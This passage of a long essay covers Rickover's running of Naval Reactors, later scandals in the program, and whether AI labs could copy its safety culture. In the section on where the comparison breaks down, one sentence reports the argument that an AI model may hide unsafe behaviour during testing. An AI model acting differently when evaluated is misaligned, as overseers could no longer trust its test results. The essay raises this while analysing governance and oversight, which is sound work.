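Beach listed Rickover's tools as "personal dominance, power, invective, and fear", though he added that Rickover used them only to further nuclear power. The representatives who wrote to Rickover every week from shipyards and factories were known as his spies. Admiral Ralph James, who was Rickover's superior for four years as chief of the Bureau of Ships, said that anyone who began to challenge Rickover "wasn't long for the program". James believed at least four of the men Rickover had pushed out could have succeeded him. Schratz agreed, but most of the officers he named were his own Naval Academy classmates.

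Rickover gave a very different account in 1954, saying that his staff and the people in the field made technical decisions together, arguing until they agreed, and that he had never had to order anything. He told the Monterey officers that free discussion needs an atmosphere without any hint of authority "or even respect", and that a subordinate who always agrees with his superior is useless. But his account is weak evidence that people felt free to contradict him, because those who were afraid to would not have told him so.

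Other people's accounts partly support Rickover. Duncan tells of an engineer who was so angry at one of Rickover's tirades that he threw the admiral's in-box on the floor, yet kept his job and Rickover's regard. When distrust built up between Naval Reactors and a contractor, Rickover sent people from both sides away together, with no agenda, for a weekend, a week or however long they needed to talk until they could deal with each other as individuals. His staff called these sessions Quaker meetings, according to Yang. Rickover also sent his own staff away to talk among themselves. Theodore Rockwell, his longtime technical director, recalled in *The Rickover Effect* (1992) that they swam, ate sandwiches and came back with some useful ideas, not all of which Rickover accepted. Rickover may have understood that people would talk more freely without him.

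James and Rickover could both be right, since Rickover apparently kept engineers who shouted back at him about a valve but got rid of officers who looked like possible successors. He seems to have enjoyed his reputation. In a note he dictated for Duncan, he said he was disappointed that people compared him to Captain Bligh, because he considered himself more like Attila the Hun.

### Rival reactors and weak supervision

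Schratz argued that Rickover stifled every other kind of plant after the *Nautilus* succeeded. Rickover never went back to the liquid-sodium reactor he had taken out of *Seawolf*, despite two decades of advances in nuclear technology. He also blocked lightweight reactors proposed by the Office of Naval Research, and nobody pursued a plan to combine a small reactor for cruising with gas turbines for high speed. Richard Laning, *Seawolf*'s first captain, thought a successful revolutionary should be given five years "and then shot", or at least removed, because by then he has stopped advancing.

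Rickover replied that the lighter designs were unsafe. He had a stake in that answer, but the Soviet navy tried the alternative. Schratz cites its fast, deep-diving Alfa submarines as something Rickover's program never matched. Their reactors used liquid-metal coolant, which crews had to keep hot so that it would not solidify. In 1972 it solidified in the first Alfa and ruined the plant. The Alfas' record suggests that Rickover's caution was sensible, though it is weak evidence of what American engineers might have built.

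His preference for large reactors also made submarines more expensive. In 1982 a *Los Angeles*-class submarine cost more than $600 million, according to The New York Review of Books, and some naval officers argued that the same money would buy three or four times as many diesel-electric boats. Rickover's office also had an interest in other design choices. Schratz wrote that the Trident missile submarine needed a new reactor only because the Navy chose a missile too big for existing tubes, which required a much larger hull. He cited a 1975 government commission's case study that found the strategic need for this design was secondary.

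Rickover largely escaped normal supervision because he could appeal to Congress. After the Navy passed him over for rear admiral, a Senate committee refused in 1953 to promote 39 other captains until the Navy included him, according to Time's *Hyman George Rickover*. When he reached retirement age, successive presidents extended his service. On the evening *Thresher* sank, he telephoned the chief of the Bureau of Ships to say that he was responsible only for the submarine's propulsion plant. The chief thought the call "thoroughly dishonest". Rickover was right about his formal duties, but limiting his responsibility that same evening seems at odds with the total responsibility he preached.

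Milton Shaw took Rickover's methods to the civilian side of the AEC. He had worked on *Nautilus* and *Enterprise* under Rickover, and he directed the commission's reactor development from 1964 to 1973. According to the Naval Submarine League, the commission's laboratories were used to a good deal of autonomy, whereas Naval Reactors directed technical work from headquarters. Shaw concentrated money and effort on a sodium-cooled breeder, a reactor meant to make more fuel than it uses. He cut safety research and ended the molten-salt reactor project at Oak Ridge. He resigned in protest in 1973, when the commission's new chair, Dixy Lee Ray, took safety research away from his division. The breeder project he favored at Clinch River, Tennessee, never produced a working plant.

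Critics often hold Shaw's record against Rickover, but Rickover did not run the civilian program, and he had rejected sodium for his own ships. Some of Shaw's fiercest critics also advocate the molten-salt design he stopped. Shaw brought with him the habit of choosing a design early and directing everyone toward it, which works well when the choice is right. In civilian power, nobody yet knew which breeder to build, and cutting the safety work made a mistake harder to catch.

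### The gifts

In May 1985, Lehman put a letter of censure in Rickover's file for accepting gifts from General Dynamics, whose Electric Boat shipyard built many of his submarines. Time's *Fresh Fish for Rickover* reported that the Navy counted $68,703 worth of gifts over the years, some of which Rickover had demanded. They included diamond earrings and a jade pendant worth $1,125, dry cleaning for his suits, 504 chauffeured trips, and 30 to 50 pounds of fresh fish at each submarine launching. The Navy fined the company $676,283, about ten times the value of the gifts. Time's *Gifts for the Admiral* reported that the Navy also looked into gifts from Newport News Shipbuilding, General Electric and Westinghouse.

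Rickover admitted taking some gifts. Duncan argued in his defense that most of their value was in business travel and lodging and in small mementos that he gave away. Lehman found no evidence that the gifts had led Rickover to lower his standards for contractors. The journalist Patrick Tyler reached the same conclusion in *Running Critical* (1986) and criticized Lehman for counting everything that could arguably be called a gift. Lehman's finding deserves some weight because he had no reason to be kind to Rickover. Rickover had also accused General Dynamics of trying to cheat the government, as Diane Sawyer pointed out when she introduced a *60 Minutes* interview with him, so if the company was trying to buy his favor, it had little success.

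The gifts Rickover accepted from General Dynamics still count against him. Executives there regarded such favors as part of the cost of keeping him happy, according to Time's *Overrun Silent, Overrun Deep*. A company that depends on one official for its contracts can't easily refuse him a jade pendant. Accepting the gifts also conflicted with Rickover's own statement to Congress that the person in charge must personally set the example.

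### What outsiders found

The best-known outside assessment of Naval Reactors came from the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, which spent almost seven months in 2003 investigating why NASA's space shuttle Columbia had broken up, killing its crew of seven. During the flight, engineers had worried about damage to the wing, but managers did not act on their concerns. The board looked for organizations that handled such warnings better, and Naval Reactors was one of them.

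The board reported that Naval Reactors insisted on hearing minority opinions. If nobody disagreed with a proposal, managers had to examine it critically themselves. Contractors put their technical recommendations in formal written reports that other experts had reviewed, whereas NASA often relied on slides. People could report bad news through more than one channel. The program had trained more than 5,000 people since 1996 on the lessons of NASA's *Challenger* disaster.

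The board interviewed NASA staff, read the agency's internal messages and reconstructed its meetings. It did not investigate Naval Reactors this way, so it was partly comparing what NASA did with the naval program's own account of its practices. The comparison also came 21 years after Rickover left. It can't show whether people were afraid of him, but it suggests that Naval Reactors could seek out dissent without him.

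Paul Bierly and J.-C. Spender studied the submarines in a 1995 article, "Culture and High Reliability Organizations", and argued that a strong culture can supply both tight central control and freedom for operators to act. A high-reliability organization runs hazardous technology for long periods with very few serious failures. Bierly and Spender were answering the sociologist Charles Perrow, who had argued that some systems make accidents almost inevitable. When parts interact in unexpected ways, operators need freedom to respond, but when trouble also spreads quickly, the organization needs central control, and Perrow thought it could not have both. Submariners share the same training and standards, so a junior watchstander can act alone and still do roughly what headquarters would want.

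Their study interprets a single case using theory and firsthand knowledge of submarines. They did not compare submarines that had strong cultures with ones that had weak cultures, and they already knew the program had a good record. Their explanation is believable, but they can't separate the effect of culture from that of a forgiving reactor design.

### After 1982

President Reagan signed Executive Order 12344 on February 1, 1982, the day after Rickover left. The order kept one director in charge of both the Navy and Energy Department sides of the program, and required the director to have a technical background and experience in naval nuclear propulsion. The director's powers ran from research and design through maintenance to the disposal of old plants, and included reactor safety and radiation control. The director also had a say in choosing and training operators, and had direct access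 to the secretaries of both departments. In 1984 Congress provided that the order would stay in force until changed by law.

The order set the director's term at eight years, which the two secretaries can shorten or extend only by agreement. This is long enough for a director to live with the results of his decisions, and unlike Rickover, he does not have to cultivate Congress to keep his job. A director can still leave early, as Admiral John Richardson did in 2015, after about three years, to become Chief of Naval Operations.

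The program reports that it has still never had a reactor accident, and most of its reactor-years have now come since Rickover left. The early years after he left are weak evidence that the program did not need him personally, because his people were still running plants he had approved. The later years are better evidence. However, the program's discipline did fail in two scandals.

### Falsified records on USS Hampton

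In 2007, sailors on the submarine USS *Hampton* skipped the daily checks of the reactor's water chemistry for more than a month and made up the results. The checks matter because poor chemistry speeds up corrosion. Examiners found the false records during a routine inspection that September. The Navy said the reactor had suffered no damage. It punished several crew members, including an officer, and removed the captain in October.

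Supervisors on board were supposed to catch the false entries, but outside examiners found them instead. That supports Rickover's insistence on independent inspection, though a false entry may go unnoticed until somebody compares it with other evidence. The Navy responded mostly by removing people, which dealt with the offenders but didn't explain why nobody on board had spoken up.

### Cheating at Charleston

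The second case occurred at the Navy's nuclear training site near Charleston, South Carolina. In February 2014 a senior enlisted sailor reported that someone had offered him the answers to a written exam. Instructors had to pass this exam to qualify as engineering watch supervisors, who oversee the enlisted operators on watch. The Navy first suspected about 30 people. By August it had implicated 78 and found that the cheating went back to at least 2007. It moved to discharge at least 34 sailors and tightened its control of the exams.

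Charleston is the more worrying case, because the cheating lasted at least seven years among the people who taught everyone else. Neither case proves that standards fell after Rickover, since nobody has searched the records of his own years as thoroughly. Both may even reflect an expectation of severe punishment that he left behind, which gives sailors a reason to hide a missed sample or a failed exam, though laziness would explain *Hampton* just as well. Inspections and signatures failed to expose the cheating at Charleston, and the Navy learned of it because one sailor refused the answers and told his superiors.

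## Naval Reactors as a model for AI labs

Few people who write about AI cite Rickover by name, and most of those who do want the armed forces to adopt AI faster. No one at a frontier AI lab (a company that develops the most capable AI models) seems to have publicly proposed running the lab on his principles.

### Who cites Rickover

In an essay, Hilger (2018), a Navy engineering officer who had served in submarines, compared AI with nuclear propulsion rather than nuclear weapons because he expected AI to improve the way navies already fight. He drew two lessons from Rickover's work, neither about safety. He admired Rickover for tackling the hardest problem first, by designing a reactor for a submarine before one for land, and he noted that an admiral above Rickover protected the project from people trying to end it.

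*Who is the Admiral Rickover of Naval Artificial Intelligence?*, by the naval officers Connor McLemore and Eric Jimenez in War on the Rocks, contains the fullest proposal. They wanted an AI office like Naval Reactors, led by a technically expert officer who would answer to the Chief of Naval Operations and control training and admissions. Their main aim was to get AI weapons to the fleet, but they also borrowed from Naval Reactors' approach to safety. Sailors would study the theory of AI before learning a particular system, and would be taught not to trust algorithms blindly. McLemore and Jimenez warned that switching off an AI system during a fight may not be the safest choice. *Thresher*'s crew may have faced a similar problem when their reactor shut down.

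They also wrote that American nuclear vessels had run for 6,200 reactor-years "without a single radiological incident". That goes further than the Navy's own claim, which covers only reactor accidents.

A July 2019 article on AI in *Proceedings*, the magazine of the U.S. Naval Institute, credited the Navy's success in nuclear energy to its shared values and processes. The writer didn't mention Rickover but took a position close to his, arguing that a failed test is never a reason to weaken a specification, whatever the cost or delay. The writer also asked whether software developers would appear at a court-martial when their system made a grave error.

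The only source that connects Rickover with companies building AI is *High Reliability Orgs, and AI Companies*, a 2022 post on the forum LessWrong. The writer called it rough notes from about ten hours of reading, and gave Rickover a few lines, saying that he seemed interesting and that his training programs might be worth a look.

Other recent essays have applied Rickover's ideas to government reform (Yang) and industrial policy (ChinaTalk's *Rickover's Lessons*). Yang did not extend the argument to AI labs, though he had advised the Energy Department on AI and worked as a machine-learning engineer.

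### The wider literature

Many more writers on AI cite high-reliability organizations or nuclear safety in general. In *Robust artificial intelligence and robust human organizations* (2018), the machine-learning researcher Thomas Dietterich argued that in high-risk uses, an AI system and the people around it must together function as a high-reliability organization. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, recommended a safety culture in which everyone takes personal responsibility for safety and can discuss problems without fear of retribution. Rickover demanded personal responsibility, but accounts differ on whether people around him could speak without fear.

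More recent papers draw mainly on civilian nuclear power. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) cites the International Atomic Energy Agency's visits to assess safety culture at nuclear plants as a precedent for auditing AI developers. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) surveys proposals to borrow nuclear liability law, incident reporting and "affirmative safety", under which a developer must show that certain risks stay below a set level. Outsiders impose these controls on an organization. Rickover was more concerned with the standards an organization sets for itself, so the papers are at best indirect support for copying him.

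Hospitals have tried to become high-reliability organizations. The LessWrong post describes a report that serious safety events fell to zero over nine years, which the writer found hard to believe. An event counted only if staff had departed from the standard of care, so the figure depends on what the standard was. Even if the report is accurate, the improvement took nine years, more than twice as long as ChatGPT has existed. The writer later spent a couple of months trying to understand why safety-minded people at DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic weren't emphasizing high reliability more, but the effort petered out.

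### Rickover's verdict on Three Mile Island

Rickover had applied his principles to a commercial company. William Kuhns, the chairman of General Public Utilities, commissioned an assessment from him in a letter of September 2, 1983, and Rickover finished it eleven weeks later. The company wanted to restart Unit 1 at Three Mile Island, which had been shut down for refueling when Unit 2 melted. According to The Christian Science Monitor, Unit 1 was still shut because of doubts about the owner's ability to run it.

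Rickover judged the current managers' attitudes, comparing 1979 with 1983 under each principle. In 1979 the company aimed only to meet the conditions of its license. It had 34 of its own engineers supporting Unit 1 and seven training staff, and up to half the operators missed scheduled lectures. By 1983 it had well over a hundred engineers and 55 training staff, and planned for each operator to spend one week in seven in training. The president received separate reports every two weeks from the station manager and from the heads of support divisions such as radiation control. An independent radiation assessor could stop unsafe work.

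Rickover distinguished principles, which he considered constant, from procedures, which have to change with circumstances. For example, he told Congress in 1979 why he distrusted simulators, but four years later he credited the company for buying one that would reproduce the control room and imitate about 200 sequences of plant failure.

The verdict has several weaknesses. The company had asked for it, and all 49 people interviewed were managers. Rickover was also partly judging people who already thought as he did. The executive vice president, Philip Clark, had come from the Navy, and the American Nuclear Society's *Looking back at coverage of TMI* notes that Clark referred to Rickover's philosophy when he wrote, as the company's president, about its response to the accident.

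A more serious weakness is that Rickover vouched for the company's integrity as well as its competence while setting aside the question of whether staff had falsified records of leak rates. That was the open question most relevant to the company's integrity, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) was still investigating it. Rickover excluded questions about earlier events because they had happened under a "thoroughly different" management, but by his own account, only somewhat more than half of the managers, professionals and licensed operators at Unit 1 had joined since the accident.

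The report did not settle the matter. About two weeks after Rickover signed it, the NRC's staff proposed restarting the reactor at 25 percent power and allowing full power only after the investigations ended, according to the opponents' *Request for Opportunity to Respond to Staff Proposal for Restart of TMI-1*. The commission had already told Congress that it would not judge management's competence until investigators finished the relevant work, as its chairman recalled in a March 1984 letter to Representative Morris Udall (NRC 1984). Five years after the accident, in *Three Mile Island Restart Decision*, Nader was still accusing the company of "staggering mismanagement" and cover-ups. The commission approved the restart in May 1985.

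Unit 1 then ran until 2019 without a serious accident. That is only weak evidence for Rickover's verdict, since nearly every other American power reactor of the period also ran without one.

### The principles in a lab

Facing the facts would mean holding a model back when the evidence about it is bad, regardless of the consequences of delay. That is easier if a lab decides in advance which test results would stop a release, because people who have spent months on a model may find it hard to judge the results fairly. AI companies have published safety frameworks meant to do this, which list capabilities that would trigger a response, such as stronger safeguards or a halt to development.

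In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) pointed out that some of these thresholds were poorly defined. At the time, Anthropic had not specified which capabilities would put a model in one of its higher risk categories, though it expected to reach that category within two years. xAI had named the tests it would use but not the scores that would trigger a response. If a threshold is vague, people who want to release a model can convince themselves that the model hasn't reached it. A precise threshold is better, but a company that sets its own threshold can also change it.

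The technical staff who work with a model will usually notice a danger first, so a lab also needs a way to get bad news from them to its leaders. For a government AI project, Hastings-Woodhouse would require reports at regular intervals, after each set increase in computing power, and whenever a model showed a capability on a fixed list. The threshold for reporting a capability would be lower than the one for stopping work, which would give leaders some warning. Rickover's weekly letters also came at regular intervals, whether or not anything had gone wrong.

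Employees may still keep quiet if they think they could lose their jobs for raising a concern. A lab may also have good reasons for keeping some information secret, as Naval Reactors does, so a worried employee may not know whom to tell. One remedy is to agree on a channel before there is a dispute. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends one that must resolve concerns, not just record them, with a representative who speaks for the employee so the employee can stay anonymous. The company at Three Mile Island had a similar channel in 1983, through an ombudsman who guaranteed anonymity and replied in writing.

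Total responsibility would mean that one person answers for a model from training to release and repair. This can conflict with a principle of modern safety engineering. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) applies to AI the engineer Nancy Leveson's lesson that "Blame is the enemy of safety", because people who expect blame hide their mistakes. Rickover had conceded part of this by 1983, when he wrote that people play down problems if they may be blamed for them. The two ideas can coexist if a lab names the decision-maker in advance and protects people who report problems to that person. Rickover's own test, whether one can point to the person responsible after something has gone wrong, is much harder to separate from blame.

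### Where the comparison breaks down

Rickover's engineers understood reactor physics well enough to calculate how a reactor would respond to a change before they built it. Nobody can examine the billions of numbers inside an AI model and work out what it will do in an unfamiliar situation. A lab therefore can't meet Rickover's requirement to identify the worst credible circumstances and design for them.

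Testing only partly makes up for this. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, argues that a capable model's possible inputs are effectively unlimited, so no finite set of tests can establish how often it fails. The Navy can at least count reactor-years, but a million uneventful conversations with a model are a poor guide to how it will behave on a new kind of task. Navaie adds that a model may hide unsafe behavior during testing. Naval Reactors has had to deal with dishonest sailors, but not with reactors that perform better under inspection.

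Rickover was also working at the limits of existing knowledge in 1954, so an AI lab is more like his early program than the fleet of 1979. But the gaps in his knowledge were mostly in engineering, such as corrosion, and he could fill them by testing materials and running a prototype. AI labs test constantly too, but they still lack a theory for working out what the results imply for the next model.

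Unlike an AI lab, Naval Reactors also had one customer and no commercial rival, and Rickover helped keep it that way by blocking other reactors. If he delayed a ship, the Navy could not buy its reactor elsewhere, whereas a lab's customers and researchers can switch to a competitor. Rickover did face pressure from admirals and from the race with the Soviet Union, but a delay could not put him out of business. Three Mile Island shows that a commercial company can adopt much of what he wanted, but that company was a utility with no rival waiting to take its customers. It also improved while regulators were using their power to keep its reactor shut, and no American regulator has that power over an AI lab.

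A submarine crew lives beside its reactor and may be the first to suffer from a mistake, while AI developers may never meet the people their models harm. This difference probably matters less than it seems to, since the sailors on *Hampton* stopped checking their reactor's water even though they lived beside it.

Another difficulty is that routines suit known hazards. The LessWrong post points out that power plants, aircraft carriers and hospitals attempt roughly the same thing repeatedly and usually find out quickly when they get it wrong. AI research is not like that, and the writer suspected that designing new aircraft would be a better comparison. For Rickover's program, that would mean studying how his engineers developed a new plant more than how sailors ran a finished one.

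It is also unclear whether anyone can transplant a culture at all. In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) warn against treating safety culture as a component that can be installed. They argue that safety depends on the whole system of people, incentives and technology, and that an organization can perform the rituals of risk management without reducing any risk. Accidents can happen even when every component works as designed, which is one way to read the loss of *Thresher*. In *Building a Culture of Safety for AI* (2023), David Manheim argues that the difficulty is motivation. Audits and standards help people who care about safety, but where people don't care, they become boxes to tick, as when carmakers cheated on emissions tests.

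AI labs may still be able to borrow from Naval Reactors. Kroll and colleagues also reject the idea that AI is too new for older safety knowledge to apply. Rickover warned against adopting single elements of his program, but he approved a company that had no prototype and still relied on some consultants. He therefore judged that a good part of the program was enough for a civilian plant, at least when its managers held to his principles.

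### What a lab could adopt alone

Competence, named responsibility, independent checks and a willingness to stop do not depend on reactor physics. If anything, people who can't predict how their machine will behave need them more. But a lab on its own can adopt some of the four better than others.

Naming one responsible person for each model is the easiest practice to adopt, since a lab could do it tomorrow at almost no cost. Choosing the person is harder. Rickover had no shareholders, while a lab's chief executive has to think about investors, and a more junior person may not be able to stop a launch the chief executive wants. The person chosen would need the authority to hold a model back, which a lab can also grant on its own.

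Competence is also largely within a lab's control. Under Rickover's standard, whoever approves a release would have to understand the test results in detail and question the people who produced them, not rely on a summary. The lab would also need enough experts on staff to challenge the work of contractors and outside evaluators. A competent manager is less likely to mistake a clean test for proof that the model is safe, although the model itself would be no better understood.

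A lab can invite outside checks, but it can't make them fully independent by itself, because it chooses the checkers and decides what they may see. Even the Navy's examining boards drew their members from Rickover's program. AI research has had little outside checking so far. Navaie examined ten papers on alignment and found that none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to make the model misbehave. One person classified this small sample, and the true share of papers citing such checks could be as high as 28 percent within the margin of error. The reception of Rickover's 1983 report suggests that a verdict that a company commissions won't satisfy its regulators or critics, however eminent the examiner. To satisfy them, a lab would need examiners whom someone else appoints, with a right of access that the lab can't withdraw.

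Willingness to stop depends most on what others do. Any lab can postpone a release for a few weeks, but if it stopped for a year, its rivals would carry on and the danger to everyone else might hardly fall. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes emergency pauses that technical staff as well as leaders could start, and a board with binding authority over the training of new models. She designed these for a single AI project under the US government. Such a project would have no domestic rival and would resemble Naval Reactors much more than any current lab does. A private lab could already give its staff the right to call a pause, but to sustain a long one it would probably need an agreement with its rivals or a law binding all of them.
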